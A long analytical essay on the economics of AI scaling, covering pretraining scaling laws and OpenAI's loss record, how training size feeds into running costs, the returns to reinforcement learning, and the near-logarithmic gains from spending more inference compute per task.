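Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought, argues that many people have misread these laws as good news about efficiency. The famous charts of 2020 have logarithmic scales on both axes, and their makers stretched them so that the lines run from corner to corner. Any power law drawn this way is a straight line that looks like steady progress, but the values on the axes show that a millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss, from 6 to 3. Computer scientists would rarely consider a method practical if the computation it needs rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy.

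Ord also applies the argument to the GPT models. GPT-2 used about 4 × 10^21 operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so each generation took roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts the usual factor at around 100. Each generation was visibly better, but Ord argues that anyone would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He accepts that research keeps lowering the compute needed for a given result, but that does not change how steeply the compute needed rises from one level of quality to the next.

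Using 70 times the compute cuts the loss by only 19 per cent under the 2020 scaling law, but removes about half of the avoidable loss under the Chinchilla law, which sounds much better. Ord thinks that Chinchilla makes the picture worse, if anything, because its curve bends away from a straight line and the compute needed to lower total loss rises faster than under any power law. He is right about total loss, but a floor on the loss would produce exactly this bend, and it is odd to count errors that no model could avoid against the returns to training.

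Ord himself gives the best reply to the pessimistic reading. People impressed by the scaling laws had noticed that a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more on a model than any previous experiment had cost. The benefits might also justify the cost, since a system that replaced a large share of human labour would be worth far more than the compute. Financial returns might even rise faster than spending, although the technical measures rise much more slowly.

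Ord and the optimists agree that the returns are smooth, predictable and steeply diminishing, so their dispute is mainly about what a lower loss is worth. The optimists also make a forecast about money, which can't be confirmed by measuring loss. How long companies can keep paying is a separate question.

### OpenAI's loss record since 2022

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses ranging from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. These losses are not comparable with those in the Chinchilla table, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text and the models use different tokens.

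Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out everything that happens in RL training.

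The fall in OpenAI's losses has sped up. In work for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers only about nine months, so the exact ratio depends on a few models.

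Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in the newsletter thezvi, thinks this is unlikely but possible. He notes that OpenAI describes the held-out sample as small. A small sample may happen to contain code that suits some models better than others.

Another possible problem is a change in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and the published record may not correct for it. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a passage of code into 100 tokens and a new one cuts it into 90. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well would then have a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.90, because each token carries more information. Such a change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the early line too flat and could exaggerate the contrast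 with 2026. It could not produce a fall among later models that share the same tokenizer.

A result from Microsoft gives some independent support to the recent figures. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and obtained a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that at least one other developer can reach that level, but not that the sample is representative. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that future comparisons between companies may need to measure loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

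### Why a faster fall does not prove better returns to compute

A chart of loss against time combines two quantities. One is how much the loss falls for each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The other is how quickly effective compute grows:

fall in loss per year = fall per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year

The yearly fall can speed up because either factor rises. Only a rise in the first would mean that the returns had improved.

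Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.1, which is about 11 per cent of GPT-4's loss of 0.91. The fall of 0.022 a year before 2026 would then correspond to effective compute growing 1.7-fold a year, and the recent fall of 0.156 a year to 36-fold growth. Physical compute and efficiency would each have to grow only sixfold a year to produce that 36-fold growth. The loss could therefore fall seven times as fast even if each tenfold increase in effective compute still lowered it by the same amount.

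The first figure is surprisingly low, given that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI seems to have put little of its added compute into pretraining at that time. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss, according to thezvi. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal over that period, mostly through RL training and reasoning.

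OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) proposes a more detailed version of this explanation. The comment suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, using computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. If so, part of the recent steep rise consists of gains delayed from the earlier flat period, and progress should slow when the backlog runs out. This is informed guesswork from public remarks, but it does not require any change in the scaling laws.

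Improvements in training text and methods also make it harder to credit progress to compute alone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for the same results to a twelfth, and better methods cut it to a little over a quarter. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

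80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts the other finding, that METR ruled out growing compute as the source of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. 10^26 is under five times the figure Ord gives for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Measuring the returns to compute alone requires holding the methods and training text fixed and varying only the amount of compute, as the experiments of 2020 and 2022 did. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each point in its record, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the exponent has changed.

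### How a training run turns into a running cost

In the earlier example of a developer who expects 100 billion queries, raising the training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion added only 9 cents to the average cost of a query. The increase is that small only if running costs stay at 30 cents a query, but a compute-optimal model grows with its training budget, and a larger model costs more to run.

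Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and the cost of producing each token rises in proportion. The running cost rises from 30 to about 95 cents a query, and the average cost, including training, rises from 31 cents to $1.05. Most of the increase comes from running the larger model. Under the scaling advice published in 2020, the model would be 5.5 times larger and the average cost would be $1.75.

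Prices show the same pattern. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that in late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3.0 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to costs.

A developer can avoid some of this expense by making the model smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and training it on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule does not account for what happens after training. The table shows three ways to reach the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the corrected Chinchilla fit. It assumes the finished model will process 100 trillion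 tokens for users, at two operations per parameter per token. Compute is in units of 10^23 operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Running compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 | 140 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 31 | 35 | 66 |

Halving the model raises the training compute by 30 per cent and halves the compute for every token afterwards. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion queries of 1,000 tokens each. Halving the model again saves much less, because the training compute quadruples and the developer has to find 29 trillion tokens of good text. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough under this formula. The more a developer expects people to use a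 model, the further down the table the best choice is.

Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that researchers trained smaller models for longer than was most efficient, though at that time the reason was limited hardware. Today, developers also use large models to teach small ones. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, as described by Understanding AI, Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but used it to produce training material for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. The compute used to train the large model then becomes part of the upfront compute for the small one. Estimates for small models often leave this out and are therefore too low.

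### GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors. Within months it withdrew the model from its API and pointed developers to the cheaper GPT-4.1. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the release as widely disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

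The extra pretraining lowered the loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports figures from Kaplan's article that compare loss with a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
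| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so a larger training run still produced a better model. But customers paid more for every token because the model was larger, and OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but extensive RL training raised their scores above GPT-4.5's.

Chips were a further constraint. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips for training and running its models at the start of 2025. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's might have occupied half of them for three months, but the company also needed them for customers and experiments. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI interpreted this as a pause and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6 once more data centres were ready.

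## Reinforcement learning: a training cost that raises running costs

The scores of o1 and o3 show that RL training works, and its returns look logarithmic on the charts that developers publish. But this evidence covers a much narrower range of compute than the evidence on pretraining. Much of the gain also depends on the model writing longer answers, which the developer pays for at every use.

### One round of training

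Most RL training uses tasks whose answers software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes one round in detail. The model makes 128 attempts at each problem, and the training software scores them and calculates for each one

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

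Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The software then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

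If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing, because their results do not differ. Microsoft AI therefore starts with 16 attempts and drops the problem unless between 5 and 80 per cent of them succeed, though it still pays for the attempts it discards.

### How much a model can learn from an attempt

In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while in RL training it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail grade. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

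Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, which is the most that a token of training text can provide. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A pass or fail provides at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the model's chance of success. This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and only 0.08 bits at 99 per cent.

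The ratio therefore depends mainly on the length of the attempts. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides 1,000 times as much information as RL if attempts are about 330 tokens long, and 1,000,000 times as much if they are about 330,000 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem, which gives a ratio of 36,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens.

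These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord does not treat them as measurements of what it does learn. Developers can also score partial success, which provides more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. Whether a solution works is nearly always useful to know, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

RL's disadvantage relative to pretraining explains its poor returns to extra compute only if the disadvantage grows during training, which happens when attempts get longer. If RL always needed 10,000 times the compute of pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. Suppose instead that the length of attempts rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total compute then rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many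 attempts. If progress follows the logarithm of the number of attempts, this halves the slope. Attempts do get longer in practice. Microsoft AI, for example, raised its limit on their length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL is a loss of breadth, because a model picks up skills in the areas its developer trains it on and few elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a less consistent pattern when they trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse.

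### Ord's estimate of the returns

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one for increasing RL training and one for increasing inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that the slope for RL training was about half as steep. A hundred times more RL training raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundred times more inference compute raised it from 20 to 80 per cent.

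Because the slope is half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord therefore concludes that RL training must grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20 to 80 per cent. That figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, the 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute.

Ord checked the estimate against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as compute grew by four orders of magnitude across the training of o1 and then o3. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes about 7,400 times the compute. This chart is the best support for the estimate because it covers the widest range.

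The other checks are weaker. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of programming and science. The pattern would imply another tenfold increase in RL training, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's. Better training tasks or a better pretrained model could have produced the same reduction.

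Ord also estimates that RL training would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. This figure combines the rough ratio of RL to inference just described with another rough ratio, taken from earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the training compute. Some of those estimates came from work on board games. The millionfold figure is much less secure than the 10,000-fold one.

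Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. The missing numbers are a minor problem, since Ord found a later version of the o1 chart with the relative amounts marked. Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used method. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI has made the same improvement. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when RL was such a small part of the bill.

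Epoch AI also points out that RL training lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate between the two inputs does not apply to those tasks.

### Cheap growth from a low base

According to Ord, developers invested in RL training despite its poor returns because scaling it up cost almost nothing at first, when they had spent so little on it. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases RL compute tenfold with each row.

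| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |
| 100 | 101 | 818% |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points to the AIME score. Raising RL compute from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9 per cent. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

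According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. RL compute would have had to grow about 27-fold to equal pretraining compute. xAI, the developer of Grok, published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that the two were already equal for Grok 4.

In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before cheap growth ended. Another millionfold increase in RL compute is out of the question, because xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the one that housed them all. The arithmetic is sound, but "cheap" is relative to pretraining, so a developer that spends more on pretraining can also spend more on RL before RL makes up most of its training costs.

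### S-curves and ceilings

The most thorough public study of RL returns, by Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The researchers varied one part of the method at a time, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

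They found that an S-curve described the results more reliably than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long training run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

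In a comparison of recipes, ScaleRL's ceiling was about 61 per cent. The model would have levelled off with more than a third of its attempts still failing, so it would not have run out of questions to get right. Different methods had different ceilings. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised one ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, whereas three repeats of the same recipe differed by only about 2 points. Many other popular techniques changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. Some methods that were ahead early in training fell behind later.

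If performance follows an S-curve with a ceiling, the logarithmic pattern of equal gains from each tenfold increase in compute can last only for a while. The table compares an S-curve with the straight line that touches it at its midpoint. It uses ScaleRL's ceiling of 61 per cent, an invented starting score of 30 per cent and B = 2, which is close to ScaleRL's value in one set of comparisons.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Logarithmic line |
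|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 35% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 55% | 56% |
| 4 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% |
| 100 | 61% | 117% |

Over a fourfold range of compute, the two differ by less than two points, but one more doubling puts them 8 points apart.

With B = 2, a run goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total gain when compute grows ninefold, but OpenAI's line for o1 and o3 stayed nearly straight over a 10,000-fold increase. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the long line probably joins several S-curves. Khatri and colleagues kept the same model and repeated the same problems, whereas a company can add harder problems, allow longer answers or start from a better pretrained model whenever progress slows.

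Microsoft AI reports logarithmic improvement over thousands of training steps, but it also reports that along the way it moved the training to newer pretrained models, raised the maximum answer length and restarted after crashes. A trend like this depends on researchers repeatedly raising the limit on what the training can achieve, so it does not measure the returns to compute alone.

### Evidence from 2026

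Later studies have not settled whether performance keeps following a logarithmic line or levels off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a logarithmic line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the runs were extended to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed close to the logarithmic line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tasks than for mathematics.

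Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success rates grew logarithmically on the training tasks and improved smoothly on new ones. But Meta measured training in steps, and each step takes more compute as answers get longer, so the growth may not be logarithmic in compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining affects the returns to RL. They pretrained small models on human chess games and then trained them by RL on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before performance levelled off, so the researchers fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of RL compute and treated it as the middle of an S-curve. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model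 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

If this holds for large models, RL has no single slope of the kind Ord tried to measure, because the slope gets steeper with better pretraining. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute to devote to RL grew with the compute budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for their 20-million-parameter model. RL was a poor use of compute when the model was badly pretrained and a better one after more pretraining. However, none of their models had more than 1 billion parameters.

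The choice of measure matters here as much as it does for pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs, not language models, in two video games. The average game score did not follow a predictable curve. They then compared the programs in pairs, counted the one with the higher score on each level as the winner, and calculated Elo ratings. These rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held at up to a hundred times the compute of the smaller experiments. As in the earlier chess example, the returns are logarithmic when measured in rating points but not when measured in odds of winning. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has such a scaling law, since in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute.

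### Building the tasks

RL training also needs tasks with reliable checks, which can take a lot of work to prepare. For mathematics and science, Microsoft AI reports that it processed millions of documents, matched questions with answers that were often in a different chapter, and rewrote proofs and multiple-choice questions as problems with checkable answers. This produced more than 5 million problems, with about 550,000 in the hardest group. The company paid suppliers for some of the material.

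Programming tasks need a working environment as well as a question. Microsoft AI began with 102 million pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to public software projects. Only 4.87 million passed the first filters, which required, among other things, that each change include tests and be linked to a reported problem. An AI agent then built a self-contained copy of each project, and software ran the tests before and after applying the original programmer's fix. Microsoft AI discarded the task unless at least one test went from failing to passing. It also removed tests that gave different results on different runs and rewrote descriptions that were too vague to follow.

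Building training tasks is mostly an upfront cost, and a developer can use the same tasks for several models. But tasks become less useful as models improve. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any problem that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time, since the model had little left to learn from it. Each stronger model therefore needs harder tasks. If harder tasks are also more expensive to build and check, spending on them will show the same diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt described for research. There are too few public figures on the cost of environments to test this.

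### Paying for longer answers

The largest cost of RL may come from running the model after training. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When the two models' answers were the same length, RL training had made the model only somewhat better. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which Sonnet 3.6 could not have used productively.

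The developer in the earlier example spends $1 billion on a training run and 30 cents on each of 100 billion queries. RL training that uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining adds about $10 million, or a hundredth of a cent per query. If the model then writes 30 times as much per query and the running cost rises in proportion, each query costs $9 to run. Nearly all of the cost of the improvement comes from using the model, even though a training method made the improvement possible.

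Epoch AI agrees with Ord on this point, though it expects the cost of any given ability to fall quickly. Harder tasks often need more steps, and RL does not seem to let models do more steps per token. Khatri and colleagues found a similar link in training, where allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance would plateau.

Developers can limit the extra length. Microsoft AI subtracted points for long answers, with a larger deduction on problems the model usually solved, so that the model kept its long reasoning for hard ones. Microsoft AI removed the deduction for the final stage, when answers could run to 128,000 tokens. Meta also penalised thinking time. On AIME, its model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and scored higher.

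RL training can even lower running costs if users are satisfied with the same quality. o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens. In the example, that reduction would cut the running cost from 30 to 10 cents a query, saving $20 billion over 100 billion queries. Raising RL spending from $10 million to $100 million to achieve it would cost only $90 million. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion would cost $9 billion, still less than the saving, even though RL had already caught up with pretraining. A further increase to $100 billion would cost another $90 billion and, if it again cut the tokens to a third, save less than $7 billion.

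## Inference compute: a cost paid at every use

RL training improves results largely because the model learns to make good use of long answers. On many tests the gain from longer answers is close to logarithmic, and the developer or customer pays for the extra length on every new task.

### Ways to spend more on a task

With a longer chain of thought, a model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again before it answers. The user also waits longer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it.

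Attempts at the same task can run in parallel on different chips, so making more of them barely increases the wait. The hard part is choosing the right answer among the results.

A team of agents combines both methods. One agent might divide a programming job into parts, assign them to several other agents, and have another test the result. If every agent reads everything the others write, doubling the team doubles the writing and roughly quadruples the reading. The best measurements come from single agents and independent attempts, so they may not apply to agents that share their work.

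### Why repeated attempts give near-logarithmic gains

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred problems in mathematics and programming. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt.

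Some small models gained even more. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent coverage on a set of mathematics problems. Coverage there counts only the final answer, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Repeated attempts help only if a model already succeeds occasionally. On competitive programming problems, no Pythia model found a single solution in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because the models' training data contained little code.

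For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, coverage rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. This is surprising, because no single problem behaves that way. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, so the chance of solving the problem goes from nearly zero to nearly certain within about two tenfold increases in attempts. The straight line appears only when a test mixes problems of very different difficulty. The table compares two invented tests. In the first, the model has a 0.5 per cent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt. The second has equal numbers of problems at five levels of difficulty, with chances of 50, 5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per cent.

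| Attempts per problem | Coverage, all problems equally hard | Coverage, five levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 5% | 29% |
| 100 | 39% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the second test, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more level within reach and adds about 20 points, until the problems run out. Cotton-Barratt explains logarithmic returns in research the same way, with money in place of attempts.

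Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. Using the records of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that failure falls exponentially on each problem, while the average over all problems follows

−ln(coverage) = a / k^b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. They then proved, under mild assumptions, that the average follows this formula at large k only if the test has a particular supply of very hard problems. Near p = 0, the density of problems must be proportional to p^(b − 1). The smaller b is, the more nearly hopeless problems there are and the more slowly coverage rises.

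The formula is not exactly logarithmic. With b = 0.3 and coverage of 10 per cent on the first attempt, successive tenfold increases in the number of attempts raise coverage to 32, 56, 75 and 86 per cent, a curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards the top. The slope depends on the test as well as the model, since removing the hardest problems would make the same model's curve steeper.

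### Picking the right answer

Coverage is the success rate of a user who can always recognise a correct answer. Programmers with good automatic tests come close to this, as do mathematicians writing formal proofs that software can check. Most other users have to choose an answer without such help.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. When they picked the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the same hundredfold increase raised the share of correct answers by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

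Voting selects the most common answer, so it fails when a mistake is more common than the correct answer. If the correct answer appears in 1 per cent of attempts and the most common mistake in 30 per cent, more attempts make voting more likely to select that mistake.

With a reliable checker, repeated attempts by a weaker model can solve more tasks for less money than one attempt by a stronger model. At 2024 prices, five attempts by the DeepSeek model at every SWE-bench Lite task cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 per cent of them. One attempt at each task by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and solved 26.7 per cent. Repeated attempts brought diminishing returns, but each DeepSeek attempt cost less than a twentieth as much as one by Claude.

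### Longer chains of thought

o1's score on AIME rose from about 20 to 80 per cent as inference compute increased a hundredfold, a gain of 30 points for each tenfold increase. Ord found almost the same rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the AIME test. Several families of OpenAI models also come close to this rate on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. For other combinations of model and test, scores rise more slowly or level off before 80 per cent.

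Developers usually plot these results with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, warns that this makes the returns look better than they are, because a straight line means that costs rise exponentially. Ord adds that o1's line looks much like the lines for repeated sampling, which is brute force. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the chart doesn't establish this. One reason to agree with him is that a chain of thought ends in a single answer, whereas coverage assumes a perfect checker that can pick out a correct answer from many samples.

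A better model can shift the line to the left, which cuts the cost of reaching every score by the same factor. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. He compares a steeper line to the effect of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip sequences of moves that cannot affect its choice. The computation needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but pruning halves the exponent, which would double the slope on such a chart.

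Ord found that Sonnet 3.7 owed most of its improvement over the older Sonnet 3.6 to longer answers. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate the model's score at Sonnet 3.6's typical length. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more. The table gives his results in percentage points.

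| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard school mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested the new model with its reasoning switched off and credited about half of the gain to each source. But even then the new model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their estimate of the gain at equal length included some gain from extra length.

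The split depends on which change is counted first. Sonnet 3.6 could not have used the extra length productively, so counting length first would credit nearly all the improvement to the RL training. Ord's order is the right one for a question about costs because it separates the improvement users get at the old running cost from the improvement they must pay for at every use. The numbers come from only one pair of models.

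### Curves for newer models

The most detailed recent curves come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of its earlier work grew too long, the model replaced it with a summary. It could also reconsider an answer it had submitted and submit another. On the five benchmarks below, the researchers told the model in half of the runs whether each submission was right.

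The table gives the average gain when the token budget rose from the highest that evaluators typically use to the experiment's limit. The last column converts it to a gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
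| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of these slopes is close to o1's 30 points on AIME. The small gain on TerminalBench mostly reflects a small increase in budget, and all six models tested on it were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems, each worth 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was right, which is more generous than judging only the final answer.

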